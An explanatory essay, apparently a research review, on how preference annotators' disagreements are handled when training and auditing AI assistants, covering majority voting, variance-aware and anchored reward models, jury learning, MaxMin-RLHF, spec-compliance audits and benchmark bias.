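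Someone also has to choose which belief a standard encodes, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They add that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Descriptive labels can help, because developers have to ask people what they think to learn what their standard should cover and whom it would upset.

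### Similar requests should get similar answers

Most prompts get only a few labels, and different people label different prompts. If those people have different standards, two nearly identical requests can receive opposite labels. Suppose 60% of potential annotators would choose the cautious answer for both requests. If each request goes to a separate random panel of five annotators and the majority decides, the two gold labels will conflict 43% of the time.

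Detailed rules reduce this risk. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, two annotators labelling the same post disagreed 26% of the time when they gave personal views and 6% when they had detailed guidelines. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its assistant, writing that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts.

Meta's developers apply it directly to labels. They changed their annotation guidelines as little as possible between batches of data, and they credit this for old and new batches working well together. As they added batches, their reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of chat comparisons rose from 65% to 75%, and it didn't get worse on the earlier material. Their explanation is reasonable, but they never tested it by changing the guidelines. Stable guidelines also didn't make the labels easy to predict. A reward model's accuracy was between 56% and 62% on later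 batches it hadn't yet trained on, and between 50% and 55% for live conversations, which is close to guessing. The team attributes this to changes in the conversations.

But a reward model learns from thousands of similar prompts at once instead of storing a separate verdict for each. If annotators with different standards are assigned to those prompts at random, their differences largely average out. The model learns something close to the 60-40 split, and the assistant then gives the cautious answer nearly every time.

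This works only if the spread is random. If strict annotators labelled most of the medical questions and lenient ones most of the legal questions, the reward model would learn to be cautious about medicine and relaxed about law, even though nobody intended that difference. Developers can prevent this by assigning annotators at random and recording who labelled what, which is much easier than getting them to agree.

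### Does leaving out contested pairs help?

Many developers deal with inconsistent labels by removing the pairs that people disagree about, as HelpSteer2 did for its main release. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for testing reward models, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

Others filter by how strongly a person prefers one response. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, and the researchers used only the pairs where someone had called one response "much better". When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same response 74% of the time after a strong preference but only 59% after a slight one. The difference could be due to chance, since there were just 75 repeated comparisons, and it reflects how consistent each person was, not how much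 people agreed with each other.

Meta ran the most direct test of filtering. Three annotators compared the responses in each pair for how engaging they were. The team then trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all three labels for every pair, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They tried both a pointwise model, which scores one response at a time, and a pairwise model, which takes both as input. The table shows the percentage of test labels each model predicted correctly.

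| Training labels | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pointwise, random test labels | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, random test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 66.8 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| All three labels | 70.6 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 61.5 |
| One random label | 71.0 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 60.7 |

Filtering made almost no difference. Its largest advantage on the unanimous test pairs was 0.8 points, and on random test labels the models trained on contested pairs usually did slightly better. Unanimous pairs may still teach a model more per pair, since there are fewer of them. But a developer has to buy three labels for every pair to find them, while the random-label method needs only one.

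*CharacterFlywheel* treats the low scores on random labels as a sign of noise and recommends testing on unanimous pairs. Some of that noise may be differences in taste. When annotators split two to one, even the best prediction matches a randomly chosen label only two-thirds of the time. *CharacterFlywheel* limits its conclusion to engagement, which it calls inherently subjective, and suggests that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

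Two other studies seem more favourable to filtering, but both select pairs with a model instead of asking people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had a small language model label preference pairs, then trained a larger one on the 30% that the small model labelled most confidently. The larger model averaged 70.0 on the study's accuracy measure, against 66.7 when trained on all the pairs. But a small model's confidence is a poor guide to whether people agree, since even much larger models often predict consensus on items that divide annotators.

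For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), developers used two reward models to check existing labels, keeping those that matched the models' verdicts and reversing the rest. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. If opinion on the reversed pairs had been evenly split, people would have agreed with only about half of the reversals, so most of the original labels on those pairs were probably mistakes or the views of a small minority. This is good evidence for correcting errors, but it provides little evidence about pairs on which opinion is really split.

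### Divided labels cost more

When 90% of people prefer response A, a single label identifies the more popular response 90% of the time. When 60% prefer A, a developer needs about 40 labels to identify it as reliably. At 55% the number is about 160, at 51% it is about 4,100, and at 50% there is no majority. So a developer who pays per label would much rather have annotators who agree.

Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs in descriptive data would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item. They cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but for only 15 posts. They present this as a difficulty for anyone surveying opinion. It may also give the makers of assistants a budgetary reason to want labels that converge, but that is an inference the paper doesn't make.

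The cost of finding the majority has to be weighed against the cost of getting it wrong, which is lower when opinion is divided. If a developer picks B when 60% prefer A, the share of people who get the response they prefer falls by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%. If 90% prefer A, it falls by 80 points. With one label per pair, the expected loss is the same in both cases:

60-40 split: 0.4 × 20 = 8 points

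90-10 split: 0.1 × 80 = 8 points

With five labels, it falls to 6.3 points for the divided pair and 0.7 points for the other. Extra labels help much more where most people already agree, so a developer who only wants to please as many users as possible has little reason to buy 40 labels for a 60-40 pair. The exception is a pair where one side has far more at stake, as with the students who need information about financial aid.

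Getting annotators to agree also takes work. Someone has to write the guidelines and revise them when they fail, and annotators need training and time to look things up. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

### An auditor needs something fixed to check against

People can show that an assistant has misbehaved only if someone has written down how it should behave. This argument has the clearest supporters. OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Anthropic says that publishing its constitution lets people see which of its model's behaviours are intended. Röttger and colleagues make the same case for annotation guidelines, which outsiders can read and challenge. The law professor Yuval Shany, in an article on Anthropic's constitution, considers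 the document a real contribution to accountability, although many parts of it state broad principles instead of clear-cut rules (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how OpenAI runs such an audit. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response from 1 to 7, counting a 6 or 7 as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. They advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, and the test is coarse, with fewer than three prompts per clause on average. The test also predates the October revision.

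An audit of this kind is only as reliable as the agreement among its readers, which varies widely. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot responses broke one rule, and they agreed with an AI judge 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts and AI judges compared pairs of responses. They agreed in 78% to 84% of cases on which response better addressed the requirements, but in only 50% to 66% on which was more clearly executed.

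Agreement can be much lower when the standard is a whole document and the cases are hard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used AI models to generate more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address his board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Three AI judges then read OpenAI's full Model Spec and decided whether responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

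The study also compared five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Where their responses differed most, all five broke its rules in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the spec. The requests in the study were designed to pose dilemmas, so readers would presumably agree more about everyday requests.

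Human readers are not clearly better. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether each response complied with a given statement from the Model Spec. Their kappas were low. *SpecEval* attributes this to most responses being compliant, since kappa falls when nearly every item gets the same label. AI judges agreed with the human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another.

A written standard therefore removes some disagreement about taste and adds some about interpretation. Guo and Wolfe dealt with this by giving the grader a short rubric for each prompt. They found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough by itself. When a rubric's verdict on a test response clashed with a person's label, they checked by hand whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong. Röttger and colleagues recommend treating disagreement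 this way in prescriptive annotation. Examples in the Model Spec could also help, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of those added in October have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases.

Perspectivists can answer that a fixed standard need not assume a single correct opinion. For example, a company could promise that its assistant will present both sides of any question on which at least 30% of a named panel take each side. An auditor could check that promise even if the panel's labels were thoroughly divided. But auditors would still have to agree on whether a given response presents both sides. Otherwise, whether the company passed could depend on who read the response.

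### Which arguments need annotators to agree?

Labels have to converge when they record whether a response follows a rule, because a rule that careful readers apply in opposite ways can't guide training or support an audit. The arguments from standards and from auditing therefore require agreement, but only on compliance. Annotators can agree that a response breaks a rule while disagreeing about whether the rule is wise. Even with compliance labels, developers who delete contested items too early lose the best evidence that a rule is unclear.

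The other three arguments require only a decision rule, fixed in advance, for turning labels into behaviour whether or not the labels agree. Majority voting is one such rule, and training on every label with a small β is nearly another. With such a rule, an assistant can give one answer, treat similar requests alike and stay within a budget even when its annotators disagree.

The rule does have to be precise. If the policy were to refuse whenever any user thinks the assistant should, the assistant's behaviour would depend on how many annotators the developer hired. When 10% of people would want a refusal, a panel of four will include at least one of them 34% of the time, and a panel of 20 will do so 88% of the time. If the developer instead asked 50 people about each kind of request and had the assistant refuse when at least ten of them wanted a refusal, it would refuse about 2% of the time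 when 10% of the public want it to, and about 96% of the time when 30% do.

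## Can the data keep the disagreement while the assistant stays consistent?

The data can keep the disagreement if the developers settle it before the assistant replies, in the labels, in the reward, or in a rule for the assistant's behaviour. Any of these can produce a consistent assistant, but they differ in who makes the decision and how easily anyone can change it later.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a contested request from MultiPref, in which a user asks what concepts would suit a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, while the other calls the question fascinating and starts to answer it. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the answer and 40% prefer the refusal.

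The developers could settle the disagreement by labeling the data with the majority vote. That would record the answer as the better response, and the reward model would train on it as if nobody had objected. If the company later decided that it shouldn't ignore two objections in five, it would have to go back to the individual votes, if it had kept them, and train again.

The developers could instead keep every vote and train the assistant on the resulting reward. As the previous section showed, this can produce an assistant that answers 98% of the time. The assistant is then consistent, but nobody chose that rate. It follows from the penalty strength β, which the developers set for a different reason.

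Or they could keep every vote and write a rule for how the assistant behaves. For instance, when at least a fifth of people would want a refusal, the assistant might help with the game's plot and mechanics but leave out anything that would work as a real plan. Every user then gets the same treatment, the 40% remain visible in the data, and the company can move the threshold without collecting new labels.

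### Reward models that predict a spread

To apply such a rule, developers need to know how divided people would be over requests that nobody has labelled. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't tell them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a variance σ². The mean is how good people find the response on average, and the variance is how much they differ. One annotator's reward for a response is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and the difference between the rewards for responses A and B has

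mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, so Zhang and colleagues based ρ on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They used ρ only in training.

They then divided the possible differences into bands. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference, with the same bands in reverse for B. Suppose that answering the video game question leads refusing by 0.4 on average. The predicted votes depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference:

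| Standard deviation | Answer much better | Answer slightly better | Tie | Refusal slightly better | Refusal much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 41% | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 15% | 16% | 14% | 22% |

With the small spread, hardly any annotators strongly prefer either response, but with the large one, more than half do, and they disagree about which is better. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted shares match the annotators' actual votes as closely as possible.

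Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) for each pair to find diverging preferences, with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means the averages (μ) are close and the spreads (σ) are large. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices and its ROC AUC for detecting pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, detection |
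|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, full labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, detection rose from 0.458 to 0.615 with no loss of accuracy. The second row shows an earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences and treats the two rewards as independent. It was much less accurate, so asking annotators how strongly they feel probably helps.

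An AUC of 0.615 means the model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair 61.5% of the time. That is only a little better than chance, and with only about 500 test pairs, the figure could be off by several points.

Suppose the scores of agreed and diverging pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the agreed pairs as diverging. The same threshold would correctly flag only about 33% of the diverging pairs. In MultiPref, 11% of pairs had significant preferences on both sides. If all the others behaved like agreed pairs, then in every thousand pairs the developer would flag 37 of the 110 diverging pairs and 178 of the other 890. About 17% of the flagged pairs would be diverging, compared with 11% of all pairs.

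This is useful for deciding where to spend money on extra labels, because the developer would have to check about six pairs instead of nine to find a diverging one. But it is much too weak to trigger a rule for the assistant's behaviour, because the assistant would miss two-thirds of the divisive requests and treat a fifth of the others as divisive. Two wordings of the same request could also easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A developer who wants consistency should attach the rule to a kind of request, such as games about political violence, and ask people about each kind to measure how much they disagree.

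### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a deeper problem with learning a spread from choices between two responses. If each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and the two rewards are independent, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ turns the number of standard deviations into a probability. A 60-40 split requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25. A difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. The data therefore can't show whether an s of 2 is large or small.

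Their remedy is to add two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors, and to label whether each response clears them. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the response clears each one, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. That gives two equations for two unknowns. Put the thresholds at −1 and 1, and suppose that 70% of people think a full answer to the video game question clears the low bar and 40% think it clears the high one. Its standard deviation is then 2.57 and its mean 0.35. If 90% think that a cautious partial answer clears the low bar but only 20% think it clears the high one, its standard deviation is 0.94 and its mean 0.21. The averages are close, but the full answer is far more divisive.

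Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with disagreement. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest model (one billion parameters) on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Skywork is an existing reward model, and the two DeepSeek models are general language models used as judges.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
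|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Anchors usually helped, sometimes by a lot. The gains were smaller on a second test, PPE Preference, where models with Skywork anchors scored between 0 and 2.2 points higher than the model without anchors. Anchors also made little difference to an eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. It scored 88.2 on RewardBench without them and between 87.6 and 88.8 with them.

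The improvement probably doesn't come from solving the mathematical problem. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number doesn't change which response has the largest one, so a developer could in theory rank responses by divisiveness without anchors. The anchors also bring in outside knowledge. Skywork alone scores 93.1 on RewardBench, far above every model in the table, and the models without anchors got no help from it. Some of the gain may just come from a weaker model learning from a stronger one.

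The anchors don't record how people differ, either. In the example, q₁ and q₂ are shares of people, but in the experiments a single automated judge placed each response in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter of its scores. Fang and colleagues used annotators' votes for the comparisons, but they discarded every pair with an even split, which removes the most contested requests. In PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are ten reward models. All the tests measure accuracy, calibration or the quality of the resulting responses, so they don't show whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement.

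The method does suggest a decision rule. Instead of choosing the response with the highest mean, an assistant can choose the one with the highest low quantile, such as the reward that 90% of people would equal or exceed:

low quantile = r − 1.28 × s

This is about −2.9 for the full answer to the video game question and −1.0 for the partial one, so the assistant gives the partial answer even though its mean is slightly lower. When Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to better choices. But they measured quality with another reward model, so the result doesn't show that fewer people were unhappy.

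### Two peaks and logical errors

A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits badly if half the annotators rate an answer 2 out of 9 and the other half rate it 8. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent this. It predicts a separate probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

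P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(i) × P(B's rating is below i)

Its developers also labelled responses as good, normal or bad, and they distinguish two kinds of conflict. If the preferred response has a worse quality label than the rejected one, they call it a logical error and delete the pair, which affected less than 0.1% of the data. If one annotator labels the pair good and normal and another labels it good and bad, they treat the difference as legitimate for the model to learn.

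This is a sensible way to clean data, but it covers only disagreement about how much better one response is, and in the video game example people disagree about which response is better. The model could represent a divided public, but little in its training would teach it to. Each training pair has one stated winner, and the training objective pushes the preferred response's probabilities towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1.

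### Does keeping the disagreement change the assistant?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. At least two people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of as little as one point.

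Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated it about 27% higher than liberals did. These figures come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

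Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models with one to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training on women's ratings improved the toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave results 5.0 points better than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings gave results 4.7 points better than training on Black participants'.

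How they handled disagreement seemed to matter more. They compared keeping every rating with using a majority vote, an average, the first person's rating, or only the responses everyone agreed on. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity by about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale.

This is the most direct evidence that developers can keep the disagreement in the data and still train an assistant with one policy, but it may exaggerate the benefit. With about three ratings per response, keeping them all gives a model roughly three times as many examples as a majority vote does, which could explain some of the advantage. Lower toxicity is also a single standard that a majority of users might share, so it doesn't show that the assistant represents the minority any better.

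### Ways to decide when people are divided

One option is the jury system described in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). The developer decides how many seats go to people with particular characteristics, and a model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a new item. The system repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match those characteristics, averages each jury's predicted labels, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

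Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another want the assistant to answer the video game question. On a jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second, support for answering averages 40%. If those numbers are reversed, it averages 60% and the verdict changes. Fixing the jury's makeup keeps verdicts consistent, and anyone who objects can see the makeup they are objecting to. The result of an ordinary majority vote also depends on who took part, but nobody has to report who they were.

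Another option is to protect the group that fares worst. This is the idea behind MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024. The developer estimates a reward for each group, then trains the assistant to maximise the lowest group's average. Here are some invented rewards for the video game question:

| Response | Group 1 (80% of users) | Group 2 (20%) | Overall average | Worst-off group |
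|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Refusal | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Partial answer | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

An assistant that maximises the average reward gives the full answer, while one that protects the worst-off group gives the partial answer. However, comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off. Adding 10 to every reward in the second group doesn't change its members' predicted choices, but it gives the full answer the highest minimum, at 8. The groups' rewards need a common zero point, such as the point at which people find a response just acceptable, so anchors based on people's own judgments would be very useful here. The developer also has to choose the groups, and a very small one could decide what everyone gets.

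A simpler option is a fixed policy for each kind of divisive prompt. The assistant can ask what an unclear request means, or present several views on a disputed question. It can also refuse whenever anyone objects, but whether it refuses then depends on how many people the developer asks, as the previous section showed. It works better to refuse when a stated share of those asked object.

Sorensen and others distinguished three broader forms of pluralism in 2024, which Ali and colleagues summarise. They place different demands on consistency:

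- An Overton assistant presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply. Asked when Malaysia became independent, it can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference, and every user gets the same reply. This is harder for the video game question, because the assistant can't both provide something and withhold it.
- A steerable assistant adopts a perspective that someone has specified. It can be consistent for each setting, but not across users with different settings.
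- A distributional assistant gives each answer as often as the population would. If 40% of people want a refusal, it refuses 40% of the time.

The distributional form makes sense for simulating an opinion survey but not for deciding whether to refuse. Someone who asks the video game question three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer, so the refusals would annoy people without preventing anything.

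### What this costs

Keeping disagreement requires several labels per item, and small panels give only a rough estimate of how opinion splits. Measuring the split for each kind of request takes fewer judgments than measuring it for every pair. A developer who asks 50 people about each of 200 kinds needs 10,000 judgments, a quarter of the roughly 40,000 in MultiPref. The categories have to be drawn well, because a rule applied to a whole category will mishandle requests that don't belong together.

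No method can recover the views of people the developers never asked. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians divided almost evenly, 49% to 48%, over whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) or treat all races and religions equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A pool drawn mostly from one of these groups would show a clear majority where the country has none. A jury can give East Malaysians more seats, but if the dataset contains only five of them, it can only fill those seats with the same five people.

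The need for each person's past labels is less of a problem for a jury, whose members stand in for the public, than for an assistant that adapts to each user.

Adapting to users also makes the assistant harder to check. An auditor who can test one policy with 600 prompts needs 6,000 to test ten settings equally thoroughly. And if one setting allows full answers to the video game question, anyone who wants a full answer can choose it. This hardly matters for length or tone, which affect only the user, but when a request could harm others, the user's preference is not the only one that counts.

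### Benchmarks that penalise a consistent policy

A developer who adopts a careful rule may also get lower benchmark scores. WildBench's automated judge always preferred the complying response when annotators disagreed over refusal, and responses that asked for clarification usually lost.

Zhang and colleagues found these cases with the reward model that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 5. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, which is high only if both extremes are likely. They averaged this product over five leading chatbots' responses to each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5%. Besides the 21 disputes over refusal, eight prompts were underspecified. So the model is a weak detector for a typical pair, but its most extreme predictions seem much more useful.

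In a separate test on underspecified prompts, an automated judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. Both policies are reasonable, so an assistant whose developer chose to have it ask for clarification would score lower for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. That would stop the unfair penalty but leave the assistant untested on the requests where a consistent policy matters most. Developers could move those prompts to a separate test and score each response against their published policy. If the policy is to ask about unclear requests, the assistant would lose marks for guessing.
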